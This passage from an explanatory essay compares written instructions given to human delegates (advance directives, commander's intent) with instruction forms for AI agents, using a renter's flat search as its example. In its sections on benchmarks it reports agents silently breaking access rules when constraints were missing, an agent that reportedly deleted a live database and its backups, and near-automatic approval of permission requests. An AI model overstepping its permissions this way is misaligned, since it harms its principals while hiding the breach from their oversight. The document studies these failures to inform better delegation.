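The FBI's test with invented investigations took even less effort. Its staff ran the test on finished software in 2004, but they could have gone through the same cases on paper two years earlier and probably found some of the 400 problems. A renter can do the same by describing an ordinary Tuesday, when they come home at seven with a bicycle, cook, take a call from work and go to bed. They might never have mentioned the bicycle if asked, "What do you want from this decision?"

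## Written wishes passed to a human delegate

The decision aids in the medical trials above help patients who make the final choice themselves. An advance directive sets out a person's wishes for a time when they can't choose because they are unconscious or too confused. One kind, the living will, gives instructions about treatments. Another, the durable power of attorney, names a surrogate, who will decide on the patient's behalf.

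The surrogate's job is to make the choice the patient would have made, often in a situation the patient never considered. An AI agent searching for a flat is in a similar position when it finds one that the form doesn't cover and the renter isn't answering messages.

### Predicting what the patient would want

Researchers can't ask an unconscious patient whether the surrogate chose correctly. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that they instead describe imaginary illnesses, such as a stroke that leaves the patient in a coma and dependent on a breathing machine. The patient says which treatments they would accept, and the surrogate separately predicts the answers. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, Shalowitz and colleagues (2006) combined 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates predicted 68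 per cent of the answers correctly.

A stranger might also score 68 per cent. If patients refused treatment in 68 per cent of the cases, anyone could get that score by predicting a refusal every time.

Ditto and colleagues (2001), in *Advance directives as acts of communication*, tested whether a written document improves these predictions. They randomly divided 401 outpatients aged 65 or over into five groups, each patient with a surrogate they had chosen, usually a spouse or child. In the control group, surrogates made their predictions without a directive. In the other four, surrogates first read one that the patient had filled in. Two of these groups used a scenario-based directive, which covers treatments for particular illnesses, and two used a value-based one, which covers what matters to the patient more generally. For each type of directive, surrogates in one of the two groups also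 discussed it with the patient.

Every surrogate then predicted the patient's wishes about four life-sustaining treatments in nine illnesses. None of the four approaches made the predictions significantly more accurate for any illness or treatment. In *Enough*, Fagerlin and Schneider (2004) put the accuracy at about 70 per cent with or without a directive.

The trial was big enough to detect a moderate benefit. If surrogates' scores had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a trial with groups of 80 would usually have detected a gain of seven points, but not one of two or three. The surrogates had just read the document and no patient was dying, so forgetfulness and grief are poor explanations for the result. It seems more likely that people who had known the patient for decades learned little from a form. Surrogates may also have predicted what they themselves would want.

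When the patient had never completed a directive, discussion left pairs more comfortable and more convinced that the surrogate understood, but the surrogate's predictions were no more accurate. A renter who feels understood after a long chat with an AI agent could be similarly mistaken.

*Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* describes an earlier trial with a similar result, in which Matheis-Kraft and Roberto had 30 older women discuss their values with their proxies. In 27 of 30 hypothetical decisions, these pairs agreed no more often than 30 pairs who had not had the discussion. People who discuss their values may already know each other better, which could explain why surveys had suggested that talking helps.

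### Doctors who had never met the patient

Coppola and colleagues (2001), in *Accuracy of primary care and hospital-based physicians' predictions*, gave doctors the same task. Twenty-four were the patients' own primary care doctors, and 17 were emergency and critical care doctors who had never met the patients. Families predicted more accurately than doctors, and hospital doctors without a directive were the least accurate. Neither type of directive helped the primary care doctors. The scenario-based directive made the hospital doctors significantly more accurate for some of the illnesses, and also more confident.

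A form can only help a delegate who doesn't already know what is in it. An AI agent dealing with a renter for the first time knows as little about the renter as the emergency doctors knew about their patients, so the doctors' result is more relevant to it than the spouses' result. The evidence is weak, though, because the study included only 17 doctors and found a gain in only some scenarios. The directive that helped also asked about treatments in particular illnesses, which is close to what the doctors had to predict. They may have copied answers from it, which is easier than working out what a patient would want in a case the document doesn't cover.

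### Five ways for a living will to fail

Fagerlin and Schneider argue that living wills have failed as a policy and that better forms cannot fix them. They say a living will works only if five things happen, and they find evidence against each. Some of these problems are specific to hospitals and dying, but others would affect any form that a principal writes for a delegate.

| What has to happen | Evidence on living wills | In a flat search |
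|---|---|---|
| People write one | About 18 per cent of Americans had done so | Software can ask for a form before the agent starts |
| They know what they will want | Almost a third of treatment preferences changed over periods as short as two years | Applies, though a search takes weeks |
| They can put it into words | Early forms were too vague and later ones asked too much | Applies |
| It reaches the person deciding | In a study of 182 patients with living wills, 16 per cent of hospital charts contained the form | Mostly a hospital problem |
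| That person understands and follows it | In one study, a quarter of patients received care that conflicted with theirs | Applies, partly for other reasons |

In an analysis of 11 studies, 71 per cent of preferences stayed the same over time. A surrogate who followed an old document exactly would therefore be wrong about as often as one who guessed. Illness itself causes some of the change. In one study, patients' desire for life-sustaining treatment fell after a stay in hospital and had almost returned to its earlier level three to six months later. A renter's wishes are unlikely to fall and recover in this way, but they may well change after the first few viewings.

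People's stated wishes also depend on how the question is worded. In another study that Fagerlin and Schneider cite, 201 older people were asked about the same treatment, described in different ways. They accepted it 12 per cent of the time when the description was negative, 18 per cent when it used the wording of an existing directive, and 30 per cent when it was positive. About 77 per cent changed their minds at least once. A delegate who reads only one of the answers cannot correct for this.

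The first living wills stated wishes too general to settle any decision. Later ones were detailed questionnaires with more questions than patients could understand. A third type, the "values history", asks about a person's broad beliefs so that someone else can infer their specific wishes, but Fagerlin and Schneider think it produces platitudes. When Schneider asked people what their own living wills said, the most common answer was "It says I don't want to be a vegetable."

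Written wishes can also fail when they depend on a condition that someone else must judge. A living will typically takes effect when the patient is terminally ill, but families and doctors are slow to decide that a patient is. On the day before they die, half of patients with heart failure still have a prognosis that gives them at least a 50% chance of living six more months. By the time everyone agrees that a patient is dying, treatment looks pointless anyway and the document changes nothing. The instruction "Sign for it if it looks good" has the same weakness, because it leaves the agent to decide when the condition is met.

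Other failures depend on the setting. Admission clerks forget to ask for patients' written wishes, relatives are overwhelmed or desperate to keep the patient alive, and doctors worry about being sued. In two large American studies, 71 and 78 per cent of patients preferred to leave the final decision about resuscitation to their family and doctor.

Fagerlin and Schneider recommend that people name a surrogate and leave out the instructions, because the surrogate will know more at the time of the decision than the patient can know in advance. This advice suits someone with a trusted spouse. An AI agent looking for a flat will also know more at the time, such as which flats are available, but it hasn't known the renter for years as a spouse has.

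Their claim that no form could ever work goes further than their evidence. They knew of only one trial of whether a directive helps surrogates predict a patient's wishes, the one by Ditto and colleagues, and they acknowledge that emergency doctors predicted better with a document. They would also still consider a living will for a patient whose situation is plain, whose crisis is imminent and whose preferences are specific and strong. Many tasks people give to AI agents are similar. The renter, for example, wants a flat this month and knows roughly what is on offer.

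### When a conversation comes with the form

A trial in Melbourne had a much better result. Detering, Hancock and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 309 hospital patients aged 80 or more to usual care, with or without advance care planning (*The impact of advance care planning on end of life care*). Planning meant discussing the patient's goals and values with a trained nurse or other health worker, usually with family present. This took a median of an hour, over one to three meetings. The staff encouraged patients to appoint a surrogate, recorded their wishes prominently in the medical notes and made sure the doctors knew about them. By contrast, in a study cited by Fagerlin and Schneider, researchers recorded doctors discussing directives with patients and found that the median conversation lasted 5.6 minutes, with the doctor talking for most of it.

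Within six months, 56 of the Melbourne patients had died:

| | Planning (29 deaths) | Usual care (27 deaths) |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes known and followed | 25 | 8 |
| Wishes known but not followed | 1 | 2 |
| Wishes unknown | 3 | 17 |

In both groups, doctors rarely went against wishes they knew about. Nearly all of the difference between them comes from the bottom row. The programme worked by getting patients to express their wishes and making sure doctors knew them, which is also what a form is meant to do.

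But the measure counts every patient with unknown wishes as a failure, including any who got the care they would have chosen. If all of them had got that care, the success rates would have been 97 per cent with planning and 93 per cent without, instead of 86 and 30. Two of the researchers also judged compliance partly from the medical notes, where a recorded plan would have shown them which group a patient was in.

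The results for relatives don't have the first problem. No relative in the planning group scored in the clinical range for depression, compared with eight of 27 in the other group. But these relatives may have benefited from the conversation itself, whether or not it changed the care.

The patients' answers changed as well. When they joined the trial, 74 per cent of those assigned to planning told a researcher they would want life-prolonging treatment. Of the 108 who went on to record their wishes or appoint a surrogate, only three wanted it unconditionally. Another 39 wanted it if the doctor expected a good outcome, 39 refused it, 25 left the decision to a doctor or surrogate, and two were undecided. A form with only "yes" and "no" boxes would not have recorded the condition that more than a third of them set.

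### The dispute over advance care planning

Morrison, Meier and Arnold, three palliative care specialists, concluded in *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?* (2021) that the practice had failed. They cite a review of 80 earlier reviews that found no evidence that planning influenced decisions or made care more likely to match patients' goals. They also cite five large trials, the biggest with 12,479 nursing home residents, which found no meaningful differences in patients' quality of life, their use of health care or how well care matched their goals. They would instead train doctors and prepare families for the real decision when it arrives.

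*What Clinicians and Researchers Should Know About the Evolving Field* is more favourable and reports largely positive results from recent high-quality trials. The two sides seem to cite the same scoping review, but they differ over which outcomes to count. Planning tends to help patients know more, feel more ready, talk to their doctors and get their wishes written down. Patients and carers are also generally more satisfied. The critics want patients to receive care that matches their wishes, and the evidence that planning achieves this is much weaker.

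Ditto and colleagues instead measured whether surrogates could predict a patient's answers about imaginary cases. The Melbourne result does not contradict theirs, because following a recorded wish takes no prediction. Surrogates could fail the prediction test even in a trial where doctors later follow every recorded wish. A form may therefore work well for the cases it covers and still be little help with others.

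Part of the disagreement may also come from averaging results across different patients. *Advance care planning (ACP) to promote receipt of value-concordant care* found that results varied with patients' priorities, and notes that most American hospitals prolong life unless a document says otherwise. So someone who wants every possible treatment gains little by writing that down. Likewise, on a form for finding a flat, the most useful requirements to write down are the unusual ones, such as a ground-floor flat for an old dog.

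Observational data are more favorable to directives but can't prove that they affect care. In a 2010 news item, I.M. Matters describes a study of 3,746 people who died between 2000 and 2006, based on interviews with their proxies. Most of those who had lost the capacity to decide and had a directive received the care it specified, but many of them might have received the same care without one.

Critics and defenders have since debated on GeriPal, a podcast, where they still disagreed about planning but found a surprising amount in common.

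### Officers who had to act on written intent

US Army officers write a "commander's intent", a short statement of an operation's purpose and the result they want, so that subordinates can still act sensibly when the plan fails. In 2000 Lawrence Shattuck, a lieutenant colonel who taught at West Point, published a test of whether this works.

In Shattuck's exercise, four battalion commanders each had a week to turn a brigade's order into their own, including a statement of intent. Their company commanders, four in each battalion, then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back. Next, the company commanders faced two unexpected situations. In one, the enemy had blocked the company from its task, but the company could still serve the battalion's larger aim. In the other, the company had finished its task easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders said what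 they expected each company commander to do, and the company commanders separately said what they would do.

The answers matched in 17 of 32 cases, or 53 per cent. In three of those, the company commander had misread the information and reached the expected answer by luck. In three more, the battalion commander accepted a substantially different answer because the company commander was thinking along the right lines. Counting these six as mismatches lowers the match rate to 34 per cent.

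These figures come from only 16 company commanders answering two questions each. Every group had a statement of intent, so the study can't show whether the statements helped. The questions were open-ended, which makes it hard to judge how good 34 per cent is or to compare it with the surrogates' 68 per cent. The study measured answers against the battalion commander's opinion, but a company commander who disagreed might have had the better plan.

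Company commanders who matched had specifically referred to the intent statement, while those who didn't match generally had not. Some who didn't match kept to their assigned mission after events had made it obsolete, or waited for more information when they needed to act. Sometimes the two officers understood a term such as "delay" differently. Time spent working together, which ranged from one week to 21 months, had no apparent effect, though an effect would have been hard to detect with so few officers.

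Intent statements often contained too much. Gary Klein collected 97 of them, which ran from 21 to 484 words. Shattuck describes a brigade commander whose long statement mostly told each unit how to do its job. A battalion commander who later asked what mattered was told, roughly, to get one task right because otherwise another unit couldn't get through. Shattuck thought this answer was arguably clearer than the written statement. A renter's form could put a similar sentence, such as "I need to sleep before early shifts", above the list of streets to search.

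### From human delegates to AI

Some of these failures begin before the delegate reads anything. The principal may answer a slanted question, use a word the delegate understands differently, or change their mind a week later. Replacing a surrogate or a captain with an AI agent does not prevent these failures.

Other failures depend more on the human delegate. An AI agent has no grief or fear of a lawsuit, and software can show it the form every time. The captains' neglect of the intent statement is harder to classify. They made their choices in a garrison exercise, so the pressure of battle can't explain it. It may have been human forgetfulness, or a habit of solving the immediate problem without going back to its purpose, which an AI could share.

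The biggest difference, which favours the renter, is that an agent can usually message them with a question, whereas a living will is used when nobody can ask the patient anything more. The agent has to guess only when the answer would come too late or when it doesn't realise it should ask.

Shattuck also turned the experiment into a training exercise in which a commander and subordinates respond separately to the same invented reports, then compare their reasoning. A renter could copy this in ten minutes. Before the search starts, the renter could write down what they would do if the best flat cost £1,420, if every quiet street were 50 minutes from work, or if a landlord wanted an answer within the hour. The agent would then answer the same three questions using only the form. If any answers differ, the form probably needs another line, although the agent may not act in a real search as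 it said it would.

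## What an AI agent does when instructions leave something out

An instruction is underspecified when it omits, or leaves ambiguous, something the delegate needs in order to do what the principal intends. The renter who asks for a flat "near the centre" and never mentions noise has given an underspecified instruction. The agent can guess, look for the answer itself, or ask the principal a clarifying question before or during the work. How much a form adds depends partly on which of these the agent does.

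### Pursuing part of an objective

An agent that works towards an incomplete objective can leave the principal worse off than if it had done nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove this for a general model, but a small case is enough to see why. Suppose a principal divides nine units of some resource among three goods, and the value of the result is

U = √x + √y + √z, where x + y + z = 9

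Square roots give diminishing returns, so the first unit of a good adds 1 to the total and the fifth adds 0.24. The principal starts with 2, 2 and 5 units of three goods and asks an agent to improve this split, but mentions only the first two goods.

| | First good | Second good | Third good | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting split | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5.06 |
| Best possible split | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5.20 |
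| The agent's choice | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.24 |

The agent takes everything from the third good because its instructions give that good no value. The first two units it transfers help the principal, who then has the best possible split. Further transfers undo that improvement, and past about 3.7 units the principal is worse off than at the start.

The principal's list was reasonable at the start, when an extra unit of the first or second good was worth more than an extra unit of the third. The mistake was letting the agent continue after this was no longer true.

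In the general model, the principal cares about any number of goods and the agent's objective covers only some of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent's work settles at a final state, every unmentioned good ends up at its lowest possible level. They also prove that the principal's loss can be as large as you like, under conditions that amount to these:

- Resources are limited, so more of one good eventually means less of another.
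- Extra amounts of a good are worth less and less compared with what they cost.
- At least one unmentioned good can fall far enough to do serious harm.
- The agent keeps going until its own objective is as high as it can get.

The nine-unit case only partly meets the third condition. The third good can't fall below zero, so the principal never ends up with less than 4.24. If the starting split had been 0, 0 and 9, which is worth only 3, even this agent would have left the principal better off.

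Two changes to the model prevent the loss. If the agent must leave unmentioned goods as they are, it can only rearrange the first two, and the principal keeps at least 5.06. If the principal can revise the objective as the work proceeds, they can stop the agent at 3, 3 and 3. Revision works only if the agent moves slowly enough for the principal to react and doesn't waste resources. If the agent might destroy a lot of an unmentioned good for a tiny gain, the only safe choice in the model is to switch it off at once. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the paper among several that discuss a third remedy, limiting how hard an AI optimises.

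Rent depends on the other things renters want, so a flat with an unusually low rent and a short commute often has something else wrong with it, such as noise from a nightclub downstairs. An agent that compares 2,000 listings on rent and commute alone is more likely to choose such a flat than an agent that compares 20, even though searching doesn't make any flat noisier.

The theory assumes that the agent gives no value to goods the instructions don't mention. But a language model's training text includes a lot about how noise affects sleep, so it may check for noise without being asked, which would help the renter. Experiments are needed to test whether agents fill gaps sensibly in this way.

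### Removing the goal, the context or the constraints

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and reporting on access logs. Each task has a fully specified request and six versions of it in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. The goal is the result the principal wants. The context is the information needed to produce it, such as which files to use. The constraints limit which data the agent may open and which actions it may take.

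One task is to count the lines in a file and submit the number. In the version with an ambiguous goal, the request is to "Pick a suitable summary" of the file. In the version with a missing goal, the request includes only the file's location and a list of what the agent must not open.

In another task, the agent has to find three time slots for a meeting with a customer and draft the invitation. The full request forbids opening protected profiles or validation packets. The ambiguous version forbids only clearly secret material, and the version with missing constraints has no such rule.

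Huang and colleagues tested five models (two from the DeepSeek V4 family, two from GPT-5.6, and GLM-5.3) with each of four harnesses, the software that runs a model, supplies its context and carries out its tool calls. This gave 20 pairs of model and harness. With three runs of every combination, the total was 48 × 7 × 20 × 3 = 20,160 runs.

For each run, a program checked completion and compliance separately. A run succeeded only if it passed both checks.

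| Request | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Agent asked a question | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
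| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points and unclear context cut it by 51.3. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0.

Unclear context also added the most tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). An average run used 107,000 tokens with the full request and about 67,000 more when the context was unclear. Huang and colleagues think agents used the extra tokens to find and compare possible sources.

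Results also became less repeatable. With a full request, 85 per cent of the combinations of task, model and harness succeeded at least once in three runs, and 67 per cent succeeded all three times. With an ambiguous goal, the figures were 40 and 11 per cent. One good result from a vague request is therefore weak evidence that the same request will succeed again.

### The failure a principal doesn't see

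When constraints were missing, agents finished slightly more tasks than they did with the full request, but they broke a rule in every one of those finished runs. A principal who receives the sales report they asked for has no reason to look into how the agent made it. If they had received nothing, or a chart of something else, they would know the request went wrong and could write a better one.

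In the access-log task, one of the DeepSeek models wrote the report twelve times, six with the full request and six with ambiguous constraints. All twelve reports were byte-for-byte identical, but the log of the agent's actions, and nothing else, showed that it had broken the access rules in five of the runs.

Asking people to approve each action may not catch much of this. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent approve 93 per cent of permission requests. Some of those requests were surely fine, but people who approve almost every request are unlikely to be reading them closely.

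A renter who forgets to tell an agent about their £1,400 rent limit will notice when it proposes a flat at £1,900. But if they forget to write "don't send my bank statements to anyone before a viewing", they may move into a flat they like and never find out that the agent sent the statements to nine landlords.

### How much of the effect comes from the test

Huang and colleagues scored every version of a task against the full set of rules, including rules the agent had never seen, so some low compliance was inevitable. A person hired to schedule the meeting would also have opened the validation packet if nobody had said it was off limits.

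In each task, the researchers also gave the agent restricted tools that looked relevant. In the meeting task, the request with missing constraints included an instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". The tool descriptions also differed between versions. In the full version, the description of the validation packet included a warning that it exposed protected credentials and wasn't needed. In the version with missing constraints, the description was "the complete validation packet for this task".

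That makes the zero success rate a poor guide to everyday use, where most forbidden actions are neither available nor recommended. It also means that the gap between the two versions reflects the tools' warnings as well as the principal's words, and a form can't change the warnings on someone else's tools.

The requests with ambiguous constraints still contained a rule against secret material, but the tool descriptions presented the restricted items as part of the job. Agents broke the full rules in more than half of these runs. A careful assistant would have asked whether the rule covered the packet, but agents asked a question of any kind in only 5.8 per cent of runs.

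The results for goals have a different weakness. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly asked what to produce usually left the task unfinished. Hardly anyone would send a request with no goal, either. The ambiguous version is closer to what people write, and its completion rate was still 51 points lower than the full request's.

The study didn't test the strongest models of its time, including GPT-6 Astra, which Huang and colleagues used to polish the paper. Newer models may guess missing details better or ask more questions, but skill at well-specified tasks doesn't guarantee either. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates with full requests and the lowest average success rates across the six underspecified versions.

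### What answers would have added

Since nobody replied to the agents, Huang and colleagues had to estimate what replies would have been worth. For each run they calculated

estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

Here C is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if it didn't, and J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. F is the success rate of the same model and harness on the same task with the full request. Suppose an agent asks what kind of summary the principal wants, gets no reply and fails. If it succeeded in two of its three runs with the full request, the estimate counts the failed run as 0.67 instead of 0. If the agent didn't ask a question, the estimate uses the run's actual result.

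This method tends to overstate the benefit of asking questions. It assumes that the principal's reply supplies everything missing from the request, including things the agent didn't ask about, and that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start. It also doesn't count any rules the agent broke before asking.

Even so, the estimated gain was only about 3 points for unclear constraints, compared with 24 points for missing goals, which was enough to lift success above the level for ambiguous goals. The difference comes mostly from how often agents asked. Among the failures that full information could have fixed, agents asked questions in 37 per cent of cases when the goal was missing and 4 per cent when constraints were missing. An agent can tell that it has no goal, but when a request contains no constraints, it can't tell whether the principal has none or forgot to write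 them down.

How often an agent asks also depends on the harness. With NullClaw, agents asked in 27 per cent of underspecified runs, compared with 9 to 11 per cent for the other three harnesses. Ji and colleagues found that Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32 per cent of runs in OpenAI's own harness and 11 per cent in another. They suspect that OpenAI's harness makes it easier for the model to ask the user a question.

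### Wrong targets and missing thresholds

Ji and colleagues studied 69 kinds of task in running and releasing software, such as deleting old branches of code or undoing a release. They varied how clearly the request stated the action, how precisely it identified the object, and how much damage a mistake could do. They ran the resulting 2,208 prompts on five combinations of model and harness. Depending on the combination, the agent changed the wrong thing or went further than it should have in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of the runs where it acted.

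Clarity about which object the request meant mattered most. Of the runs in which an agent acted, 67.9 per cent were safe and successful when the request named the object exactly, compared with 8.6 per cent when the description fitted several objects equally well. Vagueness about the action did less harm, reducing that rate from 50.9 to 29.4 per cent. Agents usually recovered from loose wording if it could refer to only one object.

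Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would have spread to other people's systems (64.0 per cent of runs) as when it would have been contained (65.5 per cent). Ji and colleagues describe a case from 2026 in which an agent reportedly deleted a company's live database and backups while working on its test system.

The models were small or older, no human approved their actions, and most of the prompts were deliberately vague, so the overall error rates don't predict how often agents make mistakes in ordinary use. The comparison between prompts is more reliable because only the wording changed, while the tasks and tools stayed the same. It suggests that people can't count on an agent to become careful when the stakes are high. If a renter has saved three flats on Mill Road, the instruction "take the one on Mill Road" is dangerous no matter how good the rest of the form is.

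In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that missing constraints reduced completion, which seems at first to contradict the result on constraints. They removed details from office, coding and tool-use tasks to make 285 underspecified versions. On one set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every original task at least once in three tries. It solved 42 per cent of the versions missing details from the goal, and 37 per cent of those missing details from the constraints.

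The two groups of researchers use the word "constraints" differently. For Pu and colleagues, constraints include thresholds and filters, such as what counts as a "top" customer, and leaving one out produces a visibly wrong list. Huang and colleagues mean permissions, which an agent can exceed and still produce the right list. A form with one box for "constraints" will collect both kinds, but the renter is much more likely to notice a missing threshold than a missing permission.

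The size of these drops is partly due to how the tasks were selected. Pu and colleagues kept tasks that the models could do, and filled half of this set with versions that agents had always failed without the missing detail. Agents can also fill some gaps correctly, and reliably did so in 15 of 233 candidate versions of office tasks. That share is low, but the researchers had deliberately looked for details that were important and hard to guess.

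Pu and colleagues let agents question a simulated user, a language model that had the original request. This raised Opus 4.5's overall success on the same tasks from 47 to 78 per cent, still short of the original 100. They also noticed that vague wording could be worse than a gap. An agent that reads "the file" may confidently pick one, but it may realise that it has to ask if the instructions don't mention a file at all. Form-processing software could therefore send back an answer like "somewhere nice" as if the renter had left the box empty.

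### Questions that people can't answer

Even if agents asked about everything, the principal might not know the answers. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this by having GPT-5 rewrite bug reports from real software projects to leave out certain kinds of information, such as error messages or the steps that trigger the bug. On 700 of the rewritten reports, removing the information cut an agent's success rate from 43.8 to 23.7 per cent.

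Details of what had gone wrong seemed to matter most, followed by guidance on how to write the fix, and then a description of what the program should do instead. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this order is only a tendency. The order would make sense, because the goal of a bug report is usually obvious but the location of the bug isn't. The most useful field of a form probably depends on the kind of task.

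Vijayvargiya and colleagues then let models ask questions before the agent started work. They counted a question as answerable if the answer appeared in the original report but not in the shortened one. "Which Python version?" is the kind of question a user can answer. "What is the optimal version?" isn't, since a user who knew that might not have needed help. The researchers trained a small model to ask about things that were both useful and answerable, and compared it with others on 250 reports:

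| Questions from | Average number of questions | Share answerable | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | – | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 34% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 37% | 35.6% |
| The trained model | 3.0 | 37% | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but with the full report | 0 | – | 41.6% |

The trained model did about as well as GPT-5, leading by three bugs, and asked two fewer questions. Across the researchers' experiments, success levelled off as the number of questions rose, while the share that users could answer fell. Reports that prompt many questions may also describe harder bugs, which would make extra questions look less useful than they are. But Pu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed only what the agent knew about the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions instead of 186 when told that the user was present and waiting to help, but its average score rose by only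 another 2 points.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues go further and argue that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's instructions. Their evidence is thin. When they left answerability out of the training, the model's questions led to fixes for only 24.4 per cent of bugs. Yet an early version of the model asked slightly more answerable questions than the final version and did no better, at 24.2 per cent, so the share of answerable questions doesn't distinguish good sets of questions from bad ones.

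In these experiments, a language model again played the user and looked up answers in the original report. A real person might know things that weren't in the report, or might have forgotten what was in it.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same group, gave six models either a full bug report or a shortened one and let them decide whether to ask questions. Most of the models rarely asked unless they were strongly encouraged to. With strong encouragement, Claude Sonnet 4 told the two kinds of report apart 89 per cent of the time, but Qwen 3 Coder never asked anything under any prompt. When the researchers made questions compulsory, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of the success rate it had with full reports, and Llama 3.1 reached 54 per cent.

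Those models are now old, but Huang and colleagues found that newer ones still seldom ask about missing details. The better models in *Ambig-SWE* explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. A form can likewise be shorter if it leaves out what the agent can look up, such as the bus timetable when someone is looking for a place to rent.

### Which fields would matter most

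Huang and colleagues advise people who are short of time to state their constraints first, then the result they want, then the inputs. They didn't test this advice, but most of the evidence supports it. If the instructions leave out a permission, the agent seldom asks about it. It finishes the task anyway, and the principal sees nothing wrong. Omissions from the field for what the agent must not do are therefore the least likely to be corrected later. That field should have separate questions about access, spending and anything that needs the principal's approval, because people asked only about "limits" will mostly give thresholds like the rent ceiling.

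A clear goal is the next priority. Unclear goals reduced task completion more than anything else, though the damage is visible and agents sometimes ask for clarification. The most valuable line of context identifies exactly which object the agent should act on. Providing information that the agent could look up saves money, but this can be left until last.

None of these experiments tests the field for weights, because the tasks had a correct result that a program could check, and no agent had to decide how much extra rent a quiet flat is worth. They don't test the failure question either, except to the extent that a worry the renter has written as a rule, such as "pay nothing until somebody has seen the flat", works like any other constraint.

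The figures also show what a perfectly completed form could add, and a real one would add less. Huang and colleagues wrote the full requests knowing exactly which rules and results they would check. A renter has no such list and will overlook some things that matter, as the business students did. Someone who has never thought about who might see their bank statements will leave that line blank, just as they would have left the subject out of a free prompt.

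As with the renters who forgot to mention quiet, the average gain depends on how many people's instructions the form changes. Success was 51.5 points higher with clear goals than with ambiguous ones. But if a form turns an ambiguous goal into a clear one for only one person in ten, average success rises by about 5 points.

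## Specifications and instruction files for coding agents

Programmers already write down much of what would go in an objective form, in two kinds of document. A specification describes one piece of work. An instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, contains guidance that a coding agent reads before every task in a project. More than 60,000 public software projects have an instruction file, so researchers can test whether written guidance helps agents with real work.

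A typical instruction file describes the project's folders, gives the commands for building and testing the program, and lists rules, such as how to format code. The harness loads the whole file into the model's context at the start of a session, along with the user's request. Usually no other software enforces the rules, so an agent can fail to follow one in the file as easily as one in a prompt.

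| | Instruction file | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Every task in the project | One piece of work |
| Line from a software project | "Install packages with this tool" | "Log users out after 30 minutes" |
| Line for a flat search | "Never send my bank statements without asking" | "One bedroom, under £1,400, from March" |

### Success with and without a file

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 438 tasks. Of these, 138 came from 12 little-known Python projects whose developers had written instruction files averaging 641 words. Each agent tried each of these 138 tasks once with no file, once with the developers' file, and once with a file it had generated with its built-in command. The other 300 tasks came from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of problems from popular projects. Those projects had no developer-written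 files, so the researchers could only compare an AI-written file with no file.

On the 138 tasks, the agents had these success rates:

| Agent and model | No file | AI-written file | Developer-written file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
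| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Developer-written files raised success by 2.4 percentage points on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Most of the gain came from Qwen3, the weakest model, while the other three gained an average of 0.5 points. Developer-written files beat AI-written ones (p = 0.038), but this was one of four comparisons and would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

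AI-written files made no significant difference to success on either set of tasks, but raised the cost of running the agents by 20 per cent on SWE-bench and 23 per cent on the new tasks. Developer-written files raised the cost by up to 19 per cent.

The files changed how the agents worked. With a file, they ran more tests, read more of the code and used the project's own tools more. They used uv, a program for installing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. The extra work cost money without solving many more problems. Overviews of the folders seemed especially useless, since agents with a file were no quicker to find the code they needed to change.

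In Gloaguen and colleagues' current results, the average task success rate rose with developer-written instruction files and fell with AI-written ones, though the drop is small enough to be chance. These results don't support the claim in their earlier abstract, which is still online, that instruction files "generally reduce task success rates".

AI-written files did help in one situation, when the researchers deleted all the other documentation from the 12 projects. They then improved success by 2.7 per cent on average and did better than the files the developers wrote. Normally, an AI-written file mostly repeats what the agent can read elsewhere in the project.

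### What passing the tests leaves out

Many of the original requests in the 12 projects were too vague to test, and some were empty. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore had an AI write a standard description of each task, with sections such as the steps to reproduce the problem, the expected behaviour and a precise specification. All the agents received these descriptions, with or without an instruction file. An instruction file might have helped more if the requests had been left vague, because the agents would have been missing more information.

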